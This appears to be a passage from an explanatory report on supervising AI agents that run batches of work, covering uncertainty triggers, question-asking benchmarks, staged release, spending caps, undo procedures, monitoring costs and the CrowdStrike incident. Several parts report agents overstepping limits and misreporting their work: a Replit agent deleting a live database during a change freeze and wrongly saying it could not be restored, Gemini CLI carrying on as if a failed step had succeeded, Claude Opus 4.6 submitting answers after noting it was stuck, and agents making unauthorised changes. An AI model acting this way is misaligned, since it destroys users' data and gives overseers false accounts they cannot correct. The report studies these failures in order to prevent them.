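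A detector's score on a balanced test is a poor guide to its performance when faults are rare. If, on a balanced set, it catches 90 per cent of faulty plans and 90 per cent of its alarms are correct, it also flags 10 per cent of normal plans. In 10,000 tasks with 20 faulty plans, it would raise 998 false alarms to find 18 faults. An operator would have to set a stricter threshold and accept a lower catch rate.

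### Why low confidence often comes too late

An agent can rate its own confidence at every step, and a harness can stop it when the rating drops. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such ratings predict failure. Five openly available models searched the web to answer difficult questions from three benchmarks, rating their confidence from 0 to 100 at each step. At the end of a run, the ratings separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. Halfway through, neither the ratings nor any measure based on the model's word probabilities exceeded 0.60.

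The researchers attribute this to changes of direction. On one benchmark, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once in 87 per cent of runs. Low confidence before such a change often referred to an approach the agent later dropped. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using the final confidence rating to decide whether to restart the task, which worked better in their tests than intervening midway.

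If an agent prepares an invoice and then sends it, the harness could request the rating between the two steps. But if an agent changes records or contacts customers throughout the task, a warning at the end comes too late to prevent those actions. Web searches may also suit this kind of trigger unusually well, because an agent can often tell that it hasn't found an answer, whereas an agent that has misread a refund rule has no similar sign of its mistake.

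*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found less reason to trust stated confidence. In experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently predict failure better than the number of steps taken did on its own. Overconfidence also appeared late in the runs, and averaging over all steps hid it.

A good prediction may not lead to a useful stop. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), which tests 14 ways of estimating an agent's uncertainty, notes that the step where an error occurs isn't always the one where intervention helps most.

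Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, compared interventions directly. They saved the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 points where an agent had to decide what to do. From copies of each state, they made the agent try every available option: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The agent then finished the task in its own way. They rated each option by the formula

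value = chance of success − λ × cost of interaction − η × chance of a critical error

A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required permission, and *λ* and *η* are the weights on the cost and the error. By this measure, an uncertain agent shouldn't ask if the answer wouldn't change what it does, but a fairly confident agent should ask if a mistake would be severe.

Asking once didn't make the rest of the task safe. Agents that had to ask a question still made a critical error later in 4.3 per cent of the trials, compared with 3.7 per cent for agents that had to take an irreversible action immediately. An operator therefore can't treat a question as a substitute for a stop before the irreversible step. The rates don't show that asking is riskier, because the irreversible option was available at only about a fifth of the decision points.

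### Do agents ask when they should?

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy shows how people and agents share the job of stopping. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. People also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, rising from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

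Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It acknowledges that these users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. In either case, someone has to be watching and notice a problem before they can interrupt, and neither is likely when an agent processes invoices overnight.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Another 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague request and 11 per cent were to get approval.

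This doesn't show that Claude Code asks at the right moments. The study counts the questions it asked, not the times it should have asked but didn't. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to ask. An agent that asked at random, with a 1 per cent chance at each step, would ask in about 10 per cent of 10-step tasks and 22 per cent of 25-step tasks. Anthropic warns that some questions may be unnecessary and that features of the product may affect the numbers. In 32 per cent of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in some of those cases the agent should probably have asked first.

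A better test includes both vague and clear instructions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a way to train agents to ask when the answer is worth having. The trained agent asked a question for 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it correctly judged whether a question was necessary in 84 per cent of cases. Agents using other methods asked questions about as often but were considerably less accurate.

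#### Gaps that appear during the work

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured information in 300 programming tasks, creating 1,131 gaps where requirements were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who gave the missing information only if the question was about a gap. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had three attempts at each task. The ranges in the table run from the worst model to the best.

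| Type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when the agent had to ask | Gaps the agent asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 86–91% | 5–39% | 14–61% |
| Changes to software | 67–85% | 1–9% | 24–36% |

The fall in solved tasks makes the agents look worse at asking than they are, because an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. An agent that has an independent 61 per cent chance of asking about each of four gaps will resolve all four in 14 per cent of attempts. The share of gaps in the last column is a better measure of how well a trigger works. Even the best model left about two in five gaps unaddressed. Newer models may do better, and Trinh and colleagues improved an openly available model by rewarding it for asking relevant questions.

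The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions, while Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. A harness could stop the agent when such a remark appears, but this wouldn't catch a model that doesn't detect the problem.

Most gaps became apparent only during the work, so asking all the questions at the start wouldn't solve the problem. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and couldn't inspect the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 per cent.

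#### Missing rules

A missing rule is even less likely to make an agent stop. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, such as setting access rights for a folder. Across 20,160 runs, the agent received either complete information or a version with something missing or ambiguous. The table shows the results for complete and missing information.

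| Information given | Task completed | Rules kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Necessary context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rule missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When agents weren't given a clear goal, they usually failed to finish, which is easy to notice. When they weren't told about a rule, such as a ban on using certain data, they finished as often as before but almost always broke the rule, and every task they completed was a silent failure.

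Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the researchers estimated what answers would have achieved. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the same task when the agent had complete information. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when a goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when a rule was missing, because agents rarely asked about rules.

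The test is hard on the agents, because they can't follow a rule nobody has told them, and the tasks included tools that made the rules easy to break. But a company that forgets to tell its agent about a new tax rule puts it in much the same position, and these results suggest the agent will send the invoices without asking.

### Errors that look familiar

The main objection to novel-situation triggers is that many errors occur in cases that look familiar. After the tax change, the customers, products and invoice formats stay the same. The agent has used the old rate thousands of times, so it has no reason to be uncertain. The number of invoices is normal, and each amount is within the usual limits. None of the five triggers fires, although every affected invoice is wrong. Adding more triggers helps only if somebody foresees which signal to check, and most of the incidents Wu audited were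 of kinds that nobody had thought to check for.

False alarms don't reliably fill the gap, because the ordinary cases they send to a reviewer are the ones with the highest scores. If the tax change affects the company's most typical customers, their invoices have some of the lowest scores, and a reviewer who reads only alarms may never see one.

Operators therefore need to combine triggers with random sampling, which gives every case the same chance of review. Suppose the old tax rate affects 100 of the agent's 10,000 invoices a day and sets off no trigger. If a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the errors she sees also checks 20 random invoices a day before they go out, she has a 0.18 per cent chance of catching any particular wrong invoice. Using that chance as *d* in the formula (1 − d)/d gives about 555 wrong invoices before discovery. If she checks 100 random invoices a day, the figure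 falls to about 110. Sampling is much slower than a trigger that works, but without it the company might not find this fault until a customer complained.

Random samples can also test the triggers. If reviewers find ten errors in a month's samples and only one of those cases had set off a trigger, the triggers are missing most errors. This works poorly for rare novel cases, because a daily sample of 20 would include one of the 20 novel tasks only about once every 25 days. The operator can instead plant novel cases and measure how many the triggers catch.

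The sampling has to continue even after a long period without errors, because a new fault can begin at any time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a similar theoretical result, a 2025 proof by Plaut and colleagues that agents that ask for help must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe.

Once the operator finds a familiar-looking error in a sample, they can write a fixed rule for it. A program that compares every invoice's tax rate with the official table would catch the next outdated rate on the first invoice, as long as somebody keeps the table up to date.

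## How can a batch be run so that one fault does little harm?

Nobody can write a rule for every fault, but an operator can limit the damage from an unforeseen one. Even if the invoicing company doesn't predict a change in the tax rules, it can have the agent send ten invoices before it sends a thousand. The table lists measures that fall between approving every action and reviewing the work afterwards.

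| Measure | What it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Dry run**: software lists the proposed changes without making them | Errors that show in the plan | Time to read the list |
| **Holding results**: changes take effect only after a review | Errors that show in the finished work | Delay for correct work too |
| **Staged release**: a small part of the batch runs first | Wrong actions before the first review | Reviews and waiting between stages |
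| **Cap**: a maximum number or value of actions | The loss in a given period | Interruptions on busy days |
| **Automatic stop**: the agent halts at a warning sign | The time a fault runs after the sign appears | False alarms and half-finished work |
| **Reversal**: somebody undoes completed actions | How long the harm lasts | Backups, records and repair work |

Researchers tested several of these measures on agents in 2026, mostly in benchmarks and simulations. None of the studies below compares how much harm live agents do with and without these measures, so the case for using them in practice rests partly on arithmetic and experience with other software.

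### Listing the changes first

For the invoicing agent, a dry run would produce a list of customers, amounts and tax rates. A bookkeeper could sort it by tax rate or compare the total with last month's, which is hard to do when invoices reach her one at a time. As with an approval request, the harness should build the list from the actions the agent is about to take, not from the agent's description of them.

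*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage servers, in which the person approving an action sees a list of the changes it would make to the system. The approval covers only that exact action, and it expires. The list can still go out of date if the records change before the agent acts, and it leaves out consequences that the software can't predict, such as how customers will respond to an email.

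The closest test of dry runs on agents gives mixed results. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of runs across 11 models, agents made a change the user hadn't authorised. In a smaller study with three models and 115 tasks, the researchers' prompt required the agent to set out its intended changes before making them. This significantly reduced unauthorised changes for only one model, Qwen 3.5 Plus. A policy of asking for confirmation reduced them by 52 to 71 per cent for all three, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

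These results show whether writing a list makes an agent more careful, but not how many errors a person would find by reading the list.

### Holding the results until review

Holding the finished invoices lets a reviewer check them instead of a plan. It can also expose errors that a reviewer would miss by checking each step alone. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks reasonable, but together they may leak the key.

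A system called Cordon makes the agent's file changes in a separate copy and puts outgoing messages in an outbox. It releases both only after checking the task as a whole. In 45 test workflows that would have broken a rule, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14. Cordon's designers adapted those defences themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing. The workflows also included deliberate attacks, and a check for leaked secrets wouldn't find an ordinary error such as an outdated tax rate. Holding the changes and messages gives the operator time to find such an error, but somebody still has to recognise it.

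Some work can't wait in an outbox. If an agent needs a supplier's answer before it can continue, it has to send the question first.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the agent runs a small part of the batch and continues only if that part passes review. With the same figures as before (1,000 invoices, 5 per cent of them wrong, and a catch rate of 0.9), the agent sends 10 invoices, then 100, then the remaining 890. The reviewer checks every invoice in each of the first two stages before the next begins, and she ends the run at the first error she recognises.

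Each invoice she checks has a 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 chance of revealing the fault. A stage of *n* invoices therefore passes with probability 0.955^n.

1. The first 10 invoices always go out, and on average 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 of them are wrong.
2. The first stage passes with probability 0.955^10, or 63.1 per cent. The next 100 invoices would contain 5 wrong ones on average, so the second stage adds 0.631 × 5 = 3.16.
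3. Both stages pass with probability 0.955^110, or 0.63 per cent. The last 890 invoices would contain 44.5 wrong ones, so the third stage adds 0.0063 × 44.5 = 0.28.

The expected number of wrong invoices is 0.5 + 3.16 + 0.28, or about 4, compared with 50 if the agent sends everything at once. The reviewer checks at most 110 invoices. Task-by-task gating would let through only 0.11 wrong invoices on average, but the reviewer would have to check all 1,000 invoices in a batch without a fault.

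If the agent also prepares the invoices in each of the first two stages but holds them until that stage passes review, the expected number of wrong invoices falls from about 4 to about 0.3, with no extra reviews. Holding works only for errors that the reviewer can see before the invoices go out.

The benefit depends on how common the fault is. The table repeats the calculation without holding.

| Share of invoices that are wrong | Wrong invoices if all run at once | Wrong invoices with staging | Chance that the fault reaches the last stage |
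|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 1.7 | 82% |
| 1% | 10 | 4.3 | 37% |
| 5% | 50 | 3.9 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 200 | 4.7 | Almost 0 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 10 | Almost 0 |

Staging is most useful against faults that would ruin much of the batch. It barely reduces the harm from the rarest fault, which is small in one batch but can continue through many. The benefit of staging also depends on the catch rate. At 0.136, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, about 26 of the 50 wrong invoices would still go out.

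The calculation assumes that the early invoices are as likely to be wrong as the later ones. If the first 110 all go to domestic customers, they can't reveal a fault in foreign-currency invoices, so the operator should start with a mixture of invoices.

### What the early stages can miss

Neither review can catch a fault that begins after the second stage. If the tax rule changes at a random point during the last 890 invoices, about 22 wrong invoices go out on average. The operator therefore needs to keep checking a sample during the last stage and should return to small stages after changing the model or its instructions.

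When harm appears late, a batch needs a waiting period between stages. Suppose nobody can recognise the error by reading an invoice, so the company relies on complaints, and one wrong invoice in ten eventually leads to one. Even if the company waits for every complaint to arrive, there is a 58 per cent chance that the first 110 invoices produce none. To catch the fault reliably, the company would need much larger early stages, which would do more harm. Waiting a week after each of the first two stages would also delay most invoices by two weeks.

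*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a working system whose developers could try changes on a staging channel before releasing them to ordinary users. Reviewers' scores on that channel fell, and the problem never reached the main system. But the records don't show whether the scores led the developers to withdraw a change, and the decline began three weeks before the first of the code changes that might explain it. Staging may have prevented harm, but this case doesn't establish that it did.

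### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update to the software that protects its customers' Windows computers. It did not release the update in stages, and the computers that received it began to crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the update 78 minutes later. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million devices and reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

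CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for this type of update, which listed 21 input fields, and the software on the computers, which supplied only 20 values. The new update was the first to require a particular value in the 21st field. When the software tried to check that value, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The program that checked updates before release was also written for 21 values.

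Four earlier updates of this type had worked normally since March. They accepted anything in the 21st field, so they couldn't reveal the fault. Their success was still one of CrowdStrike's reasons for releasing the new update.

The company already released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it didn't do so for this kind of content. It now starts with a small trial release, then moves to wider groups called rings. Between rings, it allows "bake-in time" to collect data on the effects.

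This was a loud failure, which staging handles well. If the first ring had contained 1 per cent of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would probably have noticed before releasing the update to the rest. If the update had instead stopped the software from recognising one kind of attack, every ring might have looked healthy. Stages that rely on automatically collected data can let a silent fault through, so somebody needs to check the actual results.

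CrowdStrike's quick withdrawal of the update protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but those that had crashed still needed repair. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that the number of its Windows installations online was about 99 per cent of what it had been before the update.

### Caps and automatic stops

A cap limits losses even if nobody has detected an error. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) distinguishes a cap from a confidence threshold, which doesn't limit the damage from a confident mistake. The paper also argues that a limit on each action isn't enough. An agent that can refund up to $100 at a time could still give away $100,000 in 1,000 refunds. A daily limit of $5,000 would stop the agent after 50 refunds of that size, but it would also stop it on a busy day when every refund is correct. Even with the daily limit, a fault that runs undetected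 for 28 days could cost $140,000, so review is still needed.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) tested a fixed budget for each agent that orders goods in a simulated supply chain. An agent that runs out of stock may order far too much, and the excess demand spreads to its suppliers. With the small model Qwen-3 4B, the budgets reduced total costs by a further 3 per cent. The over-ordering resembles the surplus of holiday drinks described at the start, but the simulation doesn't show how much a cap would have saved that manufacturer. A tight budget could also block a large order that the company needs. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes the same trade-off, in which limiting the damage an agent can cause also limits what else it can do.

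An automatic stop responds to a warning sign rather than a total. The server design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* stops the agent and alerts a person when the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same object or is repeatedly denied permission. It also stops the agent when a change doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. This last condition is the most useful against silent failure because it works without an error message, but it needs a measurement that improves when the agent has done its job, and many tasks have none.

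Software has to enforce these limits. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the freeze, but nothing in the software prevented the deletion. Similarly, no software enforced Knight Capital's $2 million account limit. *Bounded Loops* also reports a defect in the enforcement of its own spending limits, although everything an operator could inspect looked correct. The paper recommends asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the enforcement code. Operators can also apply Wu's sabotage validation to limits by trying to exceed each one.

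### Reversing completed actions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action and suggests how much freedom an agent should have with each. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a customer's record | Act freely |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
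| Compensable | Placing an order that the company can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing access rights | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Disclosing a confidential record | Never act without approval |

An action counts as restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person or program responsible can undo the action without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A sent message does not meet the last condition, even if the sender can delete it.

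The classes are hard to apply consistently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a selection with help from an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that the classes have reduced harm in practice.

#### When undoing causes damage

Restoring an old copy can destroy work done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later change as if by another person, and then undid the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later change in all eight tests. A method that compared the versions kept the later change when the two changes were in different paragraphs. When both affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. An undo procedure should therefore check for later changes before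 it overwrites anything.

Agents also do damage when they try to recover by themselves. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied runs in which an agent's code crashed after some of its changes had taken effect, and the agent then rewrote the code and continued. They estimate that 24.6 per cent of these recoveries did harm, with a plausible range of 16 to 34 per cent. In two thirds of the harmful cases in their sample, the agent repeated an action. In the others, it deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

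In each of the 30 harmful recoveries behind this estimate, a loud failure led to errors that the agent had not repaired by the end of the run. Most of the cases involved a shopping app, and most of the sample came from older or smaller models, so the rate may not apply to current agents. Some of the new mistakes might also have occurred without the crash.

An agent is especially likely to repeat an action when the confirmation gets lost. The service may have carried out a payment, but the agent sees only a connection error and pays again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two small models, and simple retrying duplicated an action in 53 per cent of trials. The study then attached an idempotency key to each request, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. Duplicates fell only to 45 per cent overall because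 most of the services ignored the keys. The three services that recognised them produced no duplicates. An operator should therefore check that a service supports the keys before relying on them.

A reviewer's false alarm can also lead an agent to damage correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies this problem using false reports from users. One safeguard blocked deletions and rollbacks until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed the request a second time. With two models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, this safeguard reduced the paper's seven measures of failure by 41 to 72 per cent.

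#### Keeping recovery separate from the agent

Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how the database incident ended. The agent, made by the software company Replit, told the owner that nobody could restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back. In another case, Google's Gemini CLI agent failed to create a folder but carried on as if it had. It lost the user's files by moving them to the missing folder, then couldn't restore them because it was still relying on incorrect information about where they were.

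Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need systems outside the agent. He suggests keeping a log of every operation, earlier versions of the data, and backups that nobody can overwrite. These need storage and maintenance, and they must be in place before the fault occurs. They can restore the company's records but can't undo a sent message or a disclosure, so for those the operator has to rely on measures taken before release.

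### Matching detection to the action

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes a way to decide where an operator needs the strongest monitoring. Researchers from universities and AI companies helped write the report, which defines real-time failure detection as automatic monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags unusual behaviour and either stops the agent or alerts a person.

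According to the report, how strong monitoring needs to be depends on the stakes of an agent's actions, whether they are reversible, and how much freedom the agent's design allows. An agent that moves money or deletes records needs stronger monitoring than one that works in a test environment. An agent also needs stronger monitoring if it chooses its own tools or remembers earlier sessions. The report recommends checks before, during and across an agent's steps, because no single check catches everything.

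It concedes that monitoring can cost about as much as deploying the agent. A badly adjusted monitor can also overwhelm people with alarms or miss critical failures, and companies may have too little incentive to pay for a good one. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's monitors for rule-breaking output once added 23 per cent to the computing required. Running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on suspicious cases cut this to about 1 per cent. However, a silent failure that the light check misses never reaches the thorough one.

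The proposal also gives too little weight to repetition. It lists scheduling as a low-stakes task, which is reasonable for one appointment, but an agent that confuses the day with the month could put thousands of patients' appointments on the wrong date. The operator should therefore consider how often the agent will repeat an action as well as how much harm one mistake would do.
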